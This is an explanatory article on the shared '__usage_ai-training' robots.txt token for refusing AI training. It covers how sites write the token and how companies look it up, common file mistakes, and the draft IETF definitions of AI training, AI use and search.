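# The shared robots.txt opt-out from AI training backed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

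## What the four companies announced, and how websites refused AI training before

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said they would honour a shared instruction that lets a website refuse the use of its content for training generative AI models. The instruction goes in robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that asks automated visitors not to fetch certain paths. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the proposal and said the same day that Anthropic had started building support for it. Until then, a website that wanted to refuse AI training had to address each company separately, using the name that company had chosen.

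In its simplest form the new instruction is two lines long:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line of such a rule normally names a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. Here it contains what Kelley calls a policy token, a name for a use of the content. The slash on the second line stands for the whole site.

### The announcements of 30 October

The companies announced the opt-out in five documents, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Google's post on its blog for website owners is credited to John Mueller, a Search Advocate at the company. Krishna Madhavan, a principal product manager at Microsoft, wrote that company's post for the blog of its search engine, Bing. OpenAI's post, *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, has no named author. Anthropic's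 two documents were the proposal itself, which Kelley set out in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and an email Kelley sent at 15:39 UTC to a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. In the email, Kelley wrote that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft".

Because of that difference, accounts of the day disagree about how many companies made an announcement. Sasson (2026) counts three in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, and adds that Anthropic had announced nothing as of 30 October. Cooper (2026) counts four in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, treating Kelley's email as Anthropic's announcement. Four seems the better count because the email does commit Anthropic to something, though it appeared in a place that few publishers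 read.

Headlines have added to the confusion about who belongs to the group. Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) leaves out Microsoft, although the page's own description names all four companies. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* credits OpenAI with a proposal that came from Anthropic. Microsoft is a full member of the group and added further controls of its own on the same day.

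All the companies that published a post gave nearly the same reason, which is that one shared instruction would spare websites the work of keeping a separate set for every AI developer. OpenAI called the effort voluntary and encouraged other AI providers to join it. Google told Schwartz, who reports on the search industry, that it was responding to publishers, civil society groups and regulators who had asked for an easier way to state a preference about training (*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, 2026). The shared opt-out mainly promises convenience, since each of the four companies already offered websites some way to refuse.

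Most of the argument about the proposal took place in November. On 4 November Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, wrote that the announcements and much of the coverage had left out the state of the standards work behind them. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that by 10 November publishers' representatives were objecting to both the token and the way the companies had introduced it. On 28 November Phillips (2026) wrote in *One Signal, Three Decisions* that the proposal was still an individual's draft with no formal status, and that the start dates for Google and Microsoft were in 2027.

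### Crawlers and robots.txt

A crawler starts from a list of web addresses. It requests each page, saves it, and adds any links it finds to the list. Search engines build their indexes this way, and AI companies gather much of their training text the same way. Each request includes a "user agent", a short description of the program that made it. As Sherwood News explains, a website can see names such as Google's Googlebot or OpenAI's GPTBot in this description.

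Before it fetches anything else from a site, a crawler whose operator respects the convention fetches robots.txt and looks for the rules that apply to it. The rules come in groups. A group opens with one or more User-Agent lines, each holding a name, and continues with Allow and Disallow lines, each holding a path. A regional newspaper might have this file:

```
User-Agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /drafts/

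User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /archive/
```

Googlebot has a group under its own name and may fetch everything except the drafts folder. The group with the asterisk applies to all crawlers that have no group of their own, which should stay out of both the drafts folder and the archive. A crawler with its own group follows only that group.

Robots.txt is a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of what a site's owner wants. It can't block a crawler. If a crawler requests an archive page that the file disallows, the server will normally deliver it. The file works only if the people who run crawlers program them to comply.

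Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994. Website owners and search engines followed it as an informal convention for 28 years, until the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022. The standard covers which paths a crawler may fetch, but not what happens to a page afterwards. In July 2023, Google acknowledged that the existing controls predated the new AI uses, and invited publishers and AI developers to discuss additions (Romain, 2023, *A principled approach to evolving choice and control for web content*). The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the long-term design of the internet's standards, held a workshop on the problem in September 2024. According to the workshop's report, most publishers had not foreseen AI training when they put their material online, and AI crawlers differ considerably in how they treat robots.txt because nobody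 had coordinated the practice.

### Fetching, search, grounding and training

If the newspaper publishes an investigation into waiting times at the local hospital, companies can use the article in four ways that are easy to confuse.

The first step is always fetching, in which a crawler requests the article and its operator keeps a copy. No reader has seen anything yet, and the operator could use the copy in any of the ways that follow.

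A search engine may list the article. It adds the text to its index, and a person who searches for the hospital's name sees the headline, a line or two of text and a link. If the person clicks, the newspaper gains a reader.

Grounding means giving a model retrieved web content while it answers a question. If someone asks a chatbot how long patients wait for a hip operation at that hospital, the system searches for relevant pages, finds the article and adds passages from it to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages, often with a link to the source, and is unchanged when the conversation ends. Microsoft's terms for a grounding service it sells to other businesses define the practice similarly, as temporary use for a single query and a single user, and exclude training. Microsoft also builds its grounding index differently from its search index. Search Engine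 Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026) reports why, according to three Microsoft employees: a search index helps people decide what to read, whereas a grounded system has to commit to an answer.

When the article is used for training, it joins a dataset of many millions of documents. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting text of that kind. Afterwards the model may be able to give the hospital's waiting times without looking anything up, but it would usually give no link, because the parameters do not record which page contributed what.

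If the newspaper takes the article down a year later, crawlers can no longer fetch it. Search engines drop the listing once they revisit the address, and grounding systems that draw on a current index lose the article too. But a model already trained on the article does not change, and the newspaper has to wait for a successor trained without it.

So the newspaper may well want to allow some uses and refuse others. Search brings it readers and grounding may bring some, while training brings none directly, though the newspaper may be able to sell a licence for it. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) summarises a similar case from Microsoft's announcement, in which a publisher keeps its articles out of training but still lets Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite them. An ordinary Disallow rule cannot make this distinction when one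 crawler collects pages for several uses, because it asks the crawler not to fetch the pages for any of them.

The shared token applies only to training. It does not stop a company that honours it from fetching the hospital article, listing it or using it for grounding. Sasson likewise notes that a training crawler that respects the token still requests the page. The token therefore does not reduce the load that crawlers put on a publisher's servers. The description of Moon's article wrongly says that the signal blocks scraping. TechRadar's headline also wrongly calls it an opt-out from scraping, although the summary beneath the headline correctly says that the line governs use.

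### Refusing training by naming crawlers

Before October, a newspaper that wanted to stay in search results and out of AI training would have written something like this:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
User-Agent: ClaudeBot
User-Agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-Agent: *
Allow: /
```

The three names share one Disallow rule, and all other crawlers may fetch the whole site. This works fairly well with OpenAI because the company runs separate crawlers for separate jobs. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a reference page for web developers, lists GPTBot as the crawler for training, OAI-SearchBot as the one that retrieves pages for ChatGPT, and ChatGPT-User as the one that fetches a page when a user asks for it. Under the file above, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot should not fetch the hospital article. OAI-SearchBot is covered by the asterisk rule and may fetch it, so ChatGPT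 can still find the article and link to it.

The Google-Extended entry in robots.txt controls what Google may do with its copy of the article. No crawler has that name, and Googlebot fetches the article either way. According to PPC Land, the entry covers the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers, but has no effect on Google Search. 9to5Google's *Google lets sites control whether they are used for Bard* (2023) reports that Google introduced it in September 2023 because there was no industry-wide standard. It is the closest precedent for the new token, since it already stood for a use of content in a place where a crawler's name normally goes. But it applies only to Google and covers training and grounding together, so the newspaper cannot use it to refuse Gemini training and still appear in the Gemini apps' answers.

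The file does not mention Microsoft, whose opt-out from training and grounding consisted of two tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that a site had to place on its pages. A newspaper that relied on the robots.txt file above therefore refused the other three companies, but may well not have noticed that it had left Microsoft free to train on the hospital article.

The larger weakness is that publishers must keep the list of names up to date, a task Sherwood News compares to a game of Whac-A-Mole. When another company launches a crawler that the file doesn't name, the asterisk group applies, and the crawler may fetch everything. The newspaper might learn of it a month later and add a line, which keeps the crawler away from future articles, but the company already has its copy of the hospital investigation. Names also go out of use, and specification.website lists "anthropic-ai" as an old Anthropic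 name that still turns up.

The newspaper could instead disallow all crawlers under the asterisk and then allow the ones it trusts by name. This would refuse unknown AI crawlers from the start, but it would also refuse a new search engine, a library's web archive or a service that checks for broken links, and the newspaper would still have a list to maintain. It also would not help against a crawler that serves several purposes, such as Googlebot, which the newspaper has to allow if it wants to appear in Google Search.

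*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that too little technical knowledge and too little control over the tools kept content creators from protecting their work from AI crawlers. Some crawlers also ignore robots.txt. Publishers with more resources have used other methods alongside the file. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) lists terms of service and embedded metadata among the ways publishers state a preference, and paywalls and blocking particular crawlers among the ways they enforce one.

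The shared token addresses the upkeep problem for the companies that adopt it, but it does not replace the older names. OpenAI and Google said their existing controls will still apply, and specification.website advises sites to keep their rules for each company alongside the new group, because no company has yet announced that it is honouring the token. For now, a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of training still needs the list of names and Microsoft's tags.

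## How the policy token works in a robots.txt file

Kelley's draft adds a name to robots.txt and leaves the rest of the format as it was. Path rules can therefore follow the token just as they would follow a crawler's name. The draft's own example refuses training for a whole site except its press kit:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Under the token, a Disallow line expresses a preference against AI training on the pages at a path, and an Allow line expresses a preference in favour. The site in the example therefore expresses "a preference in favor" of training on the press kit, as Rijo quotes the draft, rather than just exempting it from a ban. A manufacturer might well want this so that chatbots describe its products correctly.

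This is a new use for robots.txt. Eight days before the announcements, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported on a video in which Google explained that the standard covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content. Gary Illyes, the Google employee in the headline, is one of the standard's four authors.

### The design goals

Kelley lists five goals for the draft, and three of them account for much of the syntax.

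One is that a site should be able to attach a preference to individual paths as well as to the whole site. This is why the token heads a group of path rules and is not a single yes-or-no line. A newspaper could refuse training on its articles and allow it on its press releases. It could also use the pattern characters of robots.txt to refuse training on one type of file:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
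Allow: /
Disallow: /*.jpg$
```

The asterisk in the path matches any sequence of characters, and the dollar sign marks the end of the address. This group disallows training on JPEG photographs and allows it on everything else. Such patterns are easy to get wrong. Many sites add a size to an image's address, as in `/ward.jpg?width=800`. That address does not end in `.jpg`, so the rule does not match it and the Allow line applies to the photograph.

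Kelley also wanted the meaning of the rules to stay as close as possible to RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, which Koster, Illyes and colleagues set out in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. A company whose software already reads robots.txt can then handle the token in nearly the same way, by checking what the file allows for `__usage_ai-training` as it would for GPTBot.

Kelley also wants sites to be able to state a preference without repeating their existing rules, because robots.txt files can't grow without limit. RFC 9309 advises crawlers to limit how much of a file they read, though they must read at least the first 500 kibibytes (512,000 bytes).

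A crawler with its own group in robots.txt ignores the asterisk group, so a rule meant for every crawler has to be repeated in each group. If training preferences were extra lines inside each crawler's group, a newspaper with 50 such groups and preferences for 200 paths would need 10,000 extra lines. At 40 bytes a line, these would take up 400,000 bytes, more than three quarters of the amount a crawler is required to read. With the token, the newspaper writes the 200 lines once, in about 8,000 bytes.

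The limit still matters for large platforms, because only about 12,800 rules of 40 bytes each fit into the first 500 kibibytes. A video site with millions of contributors could not list a preference for each of them. Nottingham and Krishnan (2026), in *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, record the same objection to robots.txt in general, with YouTube as the example. They add that the site's administrator usually controls the file and may not let individual authors state a preference. Path rules work better for a newspaper with a dozen sections than for a site where every page has a different author.

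### Looking up the preference for a page

A company can find a site's preference about a given page in six steps:

1. Read the robots.txt file of the host that serves the page.
2. Find every group with a User-Agent line that names `__usage_ai-training`, in capitals or lower case. If there is none, stop, because the site has expressed no preference.
3. Put the rules from all of these groups into one list.
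4. Compare the path in each rule with the path of the page, starting from the first character. Keep the rules whose whole path matches.
5. Choose the rule with the longest match. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equivalent, choose Allow.
6. Read Allow as a preference in favour of training and Disallow as a preference against it.

The procedure differs from RFC 9309 only in what the answer means and in the second step, where a crawler under the RFC would next look for an asterisk group.

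Here is how the draft's example applies to three pages. The numbers are the characters that each rule matches.

| Path of the page | `Disallow: /` | `Allow: /press-kit/` | Preference about training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `/press-kit/logo.html` | 1 | 11 | In favour |
| `/news/hospital-waits.html` | 1 | No match | Against |
| `/press-kit` | 1 | No match | Against |

Both rules match the logo page, but the Allow rule applies because its path is longer, at 11 characters to 1. The order of the two lines does not matter. Only the Disallow rule matches the hospital article, so the site opts that article out of AI training.

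The Allow rule does not match `/press-kit` because the rule's path ends in a slash and this address does not. If the front page of the press kit has this address, the site has refused training on that page while allowing it on everything under `/press-kit/`. The site's owner could remove the final slash from the rule, but the shorter rule would also match a folder named `/press-kit-internal/`.

A longer rule can make an exception to an exception. If the owner adds `Disallow: /press-kit/photos/`, that rule overrides the Allow rule for photographs because it matches 18 characters of their addresses, while the Allow rule matches only 11. The rest of the press kit stays open to training.

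Paths are normally case-sensitive, so a page at `/Press-Kit/logo.html` falls under the refusal. Names on the User-Agent line are not case-sensitive. Crawlers convert letters outside the basic English alphabet to codes before comparing paths, so a French newspaper's section `/société/` becomes `/soci%C3%A9t%C3%A9/`. Southern reports that Google recommends that owners write such paths in their encoded form.

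The result is less clear when a group for the token exists but none of its rules matches the page. Suppose the newspaper's only rule under the token is `Disallow: /archive/`. The hospital article is in `/news/`, so no rule applies to it. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may fetch any page that no rule matches. If a company applied this default to the token, it would treat the newspaper as having expressed support for training on the hospital article. "No preference" seems the better reading, since the owner wrote nothing about that part of the site. An owner can avoid the problem by including a rule for `/`, which matches every page.

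### Why the asterisk group does not count

A crawler without a group of its own falls back on the asterisk group, but the token has no such fallback. Companies must not treat an asterisk group as a match for the token, according to Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, a guide for businesses that buy web data. Consider a site with this file:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /
```

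The owner has asked every crawler to stay away from every page but has expressed no preference about AI training. Kelley pointed out on the IETF mailing list that every robots.txt file that existed when the draft appeared expresses no preference.

A fallback to the asterisk group would cause worse mistakes. Many sites have an asterisk group that lets all crawlers in, because their owners want search engines to find them. With a fallback, `Allow: /` in that group would become a preference in favour of training on the whole site, even if the owner wrote the line in 2005. Kelley could have let only the refusals carry over, but owners write Disallow lines for many reasons. A shop may disallow `/search/` simply to keep crawlers out of endless results pages, which isn't evidence of its owner's views on AI.

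The missing preference hurts owners who believe they have already refused everything. It would hardly matter if every crawler obeyed the file above, because none would fetch the pages. It matters more when a company obtains a copy in some other way. For example, the newspaper might block all crawlers under the asterisk but admit Microsoft's Bingbot by name so that it appears in Bing. Microsoft would then hold a copy of the hospital article, and the file would contain no shared preference about training on it.

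Bought data raises the same difficulty. Kessler warns buyers that a supplier's promise to respect robots.txt no longer settles whether they may train on the data, since it covers only the crawling. An owner who wants to refuse both has to write both groups:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

### Why existing software skips the token

RFC 9309 allows only letters, underscores and hyphens in a crawler's name, and `__usage_ai-training` uses only those characters. Crawler software from before October 2026 therefore parses the token as the name of another crawler and ignores the group of rules under it. A site can add the group now without changing which pages Googlebot or a library's archiving crawler may fetch.

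Kelley could have introduced a new kind of line instead. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) does this with a competing proposal, a line called Content-Usage. Older software would ignore such a line too, but the companies would need to do more work to use it. Sasson points out that Google's parser, the program that reads robots.txt files, drops lines it does not recognise. The parser can already find a group by name, so to support the token Google mainly has to look up one more name and switch off the asterisk fallback.

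The double underscore protects against parsers that match names loosely. For example, the software webcanon applies a group to a crawler if the name in the file appears anywhere within the crawler's name, according to its documentation, *robots.txt compliance (RFC 9309)*. If Kelley had called the token `ai-training`, a hypothetical crawler called AI-TrainingCoursesBot that compiles a list of courses would match that group under webcanon's method and stop fetching the site. An accidental match with `__usage_ai-training` is very unlikely, because few people would put that whole string into a crawler's name.

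Skipping the group is safe for a site's search traffic, but the refusal then has no effect on a company that hasn't added support. The IETF working group's vocabulary draft acknowledges that this limit applies to any kind of preference, because a recipient won't know about one sent by a method it hasn't implemented. The site also can't tell from its server logs which companies have added support, because their crawlers request the pages either way.

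### Groups that share, repeat or contradict rules

The draft keeps the group structure of RFC 9309, so that standard is the best guide to files less tidy than the example. It lets several names share one set of rules, and Google has already used the token this way. *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes a group that Google added to the file at google.com between 17 and 22 November. The group lists the token, then 41 crawlers, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, followed by a single set of rules. With these rules, Google asks the 41 crawlers not to fetch Google Maps pages, among others, and uses the token to express a preference against training on those pages.

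Google's file also shows why repetition is hard to avoid once a site names crawlers. Search results and most of the other pages in the new group were already off limits to all crawlers, so the practical change was to Maps. But Google had to repeat the existing rules because the 41 crawlers stop following the default group once they have their own. Listing only the Maps pages would have opened Google's search results to those crawlers.

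A group shared by crawlers and the policy token is convenient when a site owner wants to close the same paths to crawling and training. A newspaper that wants OpenAI's search crawler to fetch an article, but does not want anyone to train on it, needs one group for the crawler and another for the token.

Owners can also create a shared group by accident. Someone might assume that naming the token is enough to refuse training, and write this:

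```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training

User-Agent: *
Allow: /
```

Under RFC 9309, a blank line does not end a group in robots.txt, so the two User-Agent lines share the rule that follows. The owner meant to refuse training but has instead expressed a preference for it across the whole site. An owner who adds the token to an existing asterisk group can make a milder version of this mistake. If that group's only rule is `Disallow: /drafts/`, the refusal covers only the drafts.

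A file may also contain the token twice, for instance because the site's publishing software adds one group and the owner writes another by hand. RFC 9309 requires crawlers to combine groups with the same name. If one group contains `Disallow: /` and the other contains `Allow: /press-kit/`, the result is the same as in the draft's example.

The owner's refusal can fail when the two groups contain conflicting rules for the same path. If the publishing software adds `Allow: /` and the owner writes `Disallow: /`, the rules tie because both match one character of every address. RFC 9309 recommends that Allow win a tie, so the refusal has no effect anywhere on the site. This does little harm in crawling, because an owner who notices the mistake can correct the file and keep crawlers away from then on. But a company that has already trained a model on the pages cannot easily undo the training.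 The tie-break is also only a recommendation, so two companies could resolve the same tie differently and both comply with the standard.

### Missing files, subdomains and blocked pages

A site without a robots.txt file has no group for the token and so expresses no preference. The same can happen if a site has the file but does not let crawlers read it. Some owners block AI crawlers at the server, which then answers all their requests with an error such as 403 ("forbidden"). If the block covers robots.txt, the crawler cannot read the refusal of training. Under RFC 9309, any error in the 400s means the file is unavailable, and the crawler may then fetch anything the server will give it. Owners who block crawlers should therefore still let them read robots.txt.

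Errors in the 500s mean that the server has failed, and a crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. This rule covers fetching but does not settle what a company should do with pages it collected before the failure. The company could treat the site as refusing training until the robots.txt file comes back, or rely on its last saved copy. If the failure lasts a long time (RFC 9309 gives 30 days as an example), a crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using its saved copy. For the token, this choice could decide whether an earlier refusal still counts.

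Each robots.txt file covers only one host. If the newspaper publishes at `www.example.com` and keeps old issues at `archive.example.com`, a refusal in the file at `www.example.com` does not cover the old issues. The newspaper can either keep a file at each address or keep one and redirect requests for the other to it. Crawlers should follow at least five redirects in a row, even to a different host, and must apply the rules they find to the host where they started. The preference does not follow an article that someone copies to another site. Nottingham and Krishnan note that somebody would have to state it again there.

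A site can also close pages to crawlers and leave them open to training:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /archive/

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Allow: /
```

These groups don't contradict each other, because one is about fetching and the other is about use. A crawler that follows the file stays out of the archive despite the preference in favour of training. The preference could still matter for copies that a company already has. For example, the newspaper might supply its archive to AI developers as a single download and want to keep crawlers from requesting the same pages one at a time.

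### When a company reads the preference

A company may train a model on a page months after fetching it, and the site's preference can change in between. Suppose a crawler fetches the hospital article in January, the newspaper adds the token in March, and the company begins training in June. If the company records the preference only when it fetches the page, it finds none and uses the article. If it reads robots.txt again before training, it finds the token and leaves the article out. Nottingham and Krishnan record an observation from the workshop that preferences change over time, but developers take a long time to create a model and cannot easily update it to match. RFC 9309 offers little help, because a crawler needs an answer only when it requests a page.

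It is simpler for the company to read the preference when its crawler fetches the article, since the crawler has to check robots.txt then anyway. Microsoft plans to honour the token "as it crawls", according to Rijo, which suggests it will do this. A refusal may still not take effect immediately. A crawler may use a saved copy of robots.txt, normally for up to 24 hours. If the company finds one on a later visit, it might not apply the refusal to the copy of the article it already holds.

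Reading the file again before training would let an AI developer follow the newspaper's latest wishes, but only if the newspaper still runs the site. If the domain has changed hands since the crawl, the new owner's file would determine whether the old owner's articles could be used for training. If the site has closed, there would be no file to read.

Many AI developers also train on pages that another organisation collected. If that organisation did not save the robots.txt file with the pages, the developer can look up only the site's current preference, not the one at the time of the crawl. Publishers would be safest if developers checked both preferences and left out any page that the site had refused at either time. That would require developers and the organisations that supply them to store each site's preference with its pages.

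## What counts as AI training under the proposal

A company that finds a refusal in robots.txt still has to decide which of its uses of the page are AI training. Cooper points out that the token takes its definition from the vocabulary draft. The IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group is using that draft to try to define a few categories of use that a site can allow or refuse. Version 08, from September 2026, was the latest at the end of November.

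*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), edited by Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, carries a warning, repeated above the definitions, that the text does not reflect the working group's consensus "either in whole or part". Cooper wrote in early November that the group was close to agreement on AI training, apart from some wording, and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, but was still divided over AI use.

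### Four definitions and three values

The definitions in version 08 apply to "assets", meaning digital files or streams of data, such as a web page or a photograph.

- A generative AI model is a model that somebody uses, or makes available for use, to generate synthetic content. A model for classification, ranking or scoring does not count, even if it also writes out reasons for its results.
- AI training is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". Training a model that performs only non-generative tasks does not count, even if the model could generate content.
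- AI use is giving an asset to a generative AI model as input, unless the user provided the asset directly. Anything that counts as AI training does not count as AI use.
- Search is using an asset in an application that mainly selects assets and directs users to them. Each result must link to the place the asset came from, and any excerpts must help users judge whether the result is relevant. Generated summaries do not count, but translations of titles and excerpts do.

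A company classifies each category as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If a newspaper's only statement is the token with `Disallow: /`, AI training is disallowed, while AI use and search are unknown.

Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should do when a preference is unknown. Each company may choose a default, so one could treat an unknown preference as permission and another as a refusal. The chair's list of objections in the IETF's *WG Last Call* (2025) included the choice of defaults and the difference between "unknown" and "allowed". That difference matters most to a site that uses only the token, because two of its three values are always unknown.

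### Which uses a refusal of training covers

Suppose the newspaper has refused AI training on its article about hospital waiting times. The definitions give these results:

| Use of the article | Category | Does the refusal cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining a chatbot | AI training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a chatbot | AI training | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on the article's text | AI training | Yes |
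| Training a spam classifier | None | No |
| Training a search engine's ranking model | Search | No |
| Answering a live question from the article | AI use | No |
| Writing an AI summary above search results | AI use | No |
| Training on synthetic text derived from the article | Unclear | Probably, if the developer made the text for training |

Developers first pretrain a chatbot on a very large dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The hospital article might supply the questions, or the facts the grader uses to check the answers. In all three cases, the developer uses the article to change the chatbot's parameters.

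Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, is less certain to count as training because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants discussing this agreed to keep the words "weights" and "parameters" out of the definition to avoid technical loopholes, and one suggested an explanatory note to make clear that LoRA counts. The August version nevertheless introduced the phrase "learned parameters", and version 08 keeps it without such a note. LoRA probably still counts, since the chatbot generates its text with both the original and the extra parameters, but a company could argue otherwise.

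The definition also leaves a gap in reinforcement learning, where the grader is often a separate model. A developer might train the grader on the hospital article, which would not count as AI training under the draft because the grader only produces scores. The developer then uses those scores to adjust the chatbot's parameters, so the article influences them indirectly. The definition leaves unclear whether the developer has "used" the article to modify the chatbot's parameters.

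A developer who trains a spam classifier on the article does not violate the refusal. Neither does one who uses the article to train a language model only to sort email, even if the model could write essays, because the definition depends on how people use the model. Participants at the April meeting worried that a test based on a model's purpose would allow a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer trains a model for a non-generative purpose and later uses it to generate text. Version 08 only partly prevents this. Once the developer offers the model for writing text, any further training on the article counts as AI training, but it is unclear whether the earlier training then counts too.

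When a chatbot retrieves the article to answer a question about waiting times, this is AI use, and the refusal of AI training does not cover it. If a reader pastes the article's text into the chatbot, this is not AI use, because the user provided the text. The working group has not settled whether pasting only the article's address counts as providing the article (issue 249 is open), and the April minutes record a concern that users could get around a site's controls this way. Some companies also train on conversations with users. Participants agreed that if retrieving content for an answer leads to training on it, the company must also respect the preference about training.

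An AI summary above search results counts as AI use, not AI training, so a newspaper that refuses only training cannot keep its articles out of such summaries. The refusal does cover training the model that writes the summaries, because that model is generative and its output goes beyond links and excerpts.

Synthetic text is the hardest of these cases. A developer might have one model rewrite the hospital article as questions and answers, then train a second model on the result. The definition, read literally, may not cover the second step, because the new text is a different file and the newspaper has stated no preference about it. But the developer used the article in order to train a model. Thomson argued similarly in a June 2025 chat logged by the IETF (2025), writing that the purpose of training includes any use of a model along the way. This seems the better reading, and it fits the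 rule that nothing can be both AI training and AI use. It is less convincing if a chatbot wrote the text to answer a customer and the company decided only later to train on it.

### The search override

Search providers told the working group that they train models on the pages they list, for example to rank results, according to the IETF's summary of a November 2025 meeting. This made some participants worry that a site that opts out of AI training would disappear from search results, according to minutes from the IETF (2026).

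Version 08 deals with this by counting any use that qualifies as search only as search, even if it would otherwise be AI training or AI use. Suppose a search company trains a generative model on the hospital article so that the model can translate excerpts for readers abroad. Although the training changes the model's parameters, it counts as search as long as the company uses the model and its output only for search that meets the conditions on links and excerpts.

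If the company also uses the model to write summaries or run a chatbot, the override no longer applies and the training counts as AI training. Participants had asked for this kind of limit in April because search companies might otherwise train general models "under the guise of providing search". A company that wants to respect the refusal and still use the article for search therefore has to keep its search models separate from its other generative models.

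If a site has refused only AI training, its preference about search is unknown. The draft expressly permits training for search only where a site has allowed search, but the override itself does not depend on the site's preference. The best reading seems to be that a company may train a search-only generative model on the hospital article without going against any preference the newspaper has stated.

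Keller and Thomson's August version had no such override. It allowed the training of search models only if the newspaper had stated a preference in favour of search, so a refusal of training would have covered the translation model if the newspaper had said nothing about search. The September change made a refusal of training narrower. Few newspapers are likely to mind, since most want search engines to understand their articles. A newspaper that did object could not use the token to refuse, and would have to block the search crawler altogether.

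The newspaper also has no practical way to check how a search company uses its models. Keller and Thomson write that the categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes" and avoid the internal details of AI systems. That is true of links and summaries, which anyone can see, but not of the definition of AI training, which depends on changes to a model's parameters, or of the override, which depends on where else a company uses the model.

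### Conflicting statements and contracts

A company may find several statements about the same file. For example, a photographer might embed a refusal of AI training in a picture, and a newspaper might publish the picture in a folder that its robots.txt file opens to training. If the company has no other way to resolve the conflict, it applies the draft's rule to each category of use separately. A use is "disallowed" if any statement disallows it, "allowed" if at least one statement allows it and none disallows it, and "unknown" if no statement mentions it. The photographer's refusal therefore takes precedence over the newspaper's permission.

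Within a single robots.txt file, by contrast, Allow wins a tie. If the newspaper refuses training on its whole site but its publishing software adds a permission, the permission overrides the refusal when both are in the same file, but not when the software sends the permission separately with each page. A site owner may well not know which the software does.

Contracts are an exception to the rule that a refusal takes precedence. If the newspaper refuses training in robots.txt but sells one AI company a licence to train on its archive, the licence "likely" applies despite the refusal, unless its terms provide otherwise. The newspaper can therefore refuse by default and still sell permission to particular companies.

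It is less clear what happens when the other document is a website's terms of use. In April, one participant proposed stating that these terms legally override the preferences. Others objected that a site writes its terms of use alone, while both sides negotiate a licence, and that the legal effect would vary between countries. Another objection was that terms of use mostly concern human visitors, whereas the preferences are for crawlers. Keller and Thomson did not include such a rule in version 08.

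### Preferences that travel with a model

Under a new proposal in version 08, a developer who distributes a model would also have to pass on the preferences that applied to the training material in order to comply with preferences about training. The developer could either describe the full range of those preferences or state which uses of the model are consistent with them. The working group has not decided whether to keep this requirement and is tracking the question as issue 245.

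The search override is a good reason to keep the notice. Suppose a search company trains a generative model on articles whose publishers refused AI training, uses it only for search, and later releases it for anyone to download. A start-up could turn the model into a chatbot without knowing that those publishers had refused. With a notice that the model is for search only, the start-up would at least know about the restriction.

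The requirement could be hard to meet because a model may learn from many millions of documents with different preferences, though the option to state only the permitted uses makes this more manageable. It also fits poorly with the rest of the draft, which lets companies decide whether to follow preferences at all. The proposal would matter much less for an ordinary chatbot if its developer had left every page with a refusal out of training, because there would be no refusals to pass on.

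### How the categories changed

The list of categories has shrunk and then grown again since 2025:

| Version | Date | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 02 | July 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
| 03 | September 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| 06 | April 2026 | AI model training, search |
| 07 | August 2026 | AI model training, search |
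| 08 | September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search |

The July 2025 version of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) nested its categories inside one another. Automated processing contained all the others, so a site could refuse everything with one statement and then make an exception for search. According to IETF slides from November 2025, supporters wanted this broad category to cover unforeseen uses, while opponents feared unintended consequences. Both concerns are reasonable. A general refusal in 2015 would have covered chatbots before most publishers had heard of them, but it could also have blocked new tools those publishers would have welcomed. The current draft no longer includes the broad category, so a site cannot use its vocabulary to refuse unforeseen uses.

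The main dispute over the definition of AI training was how many kinds of model it should cover. At the April meeting, some participants did not want an opt-out to affect spam filters, security tools or software that detects images of child sexual abuse. Others preferred a broad definition because of the bait-and-switch problem, and a poll of the room strongly favoured the broad definition.

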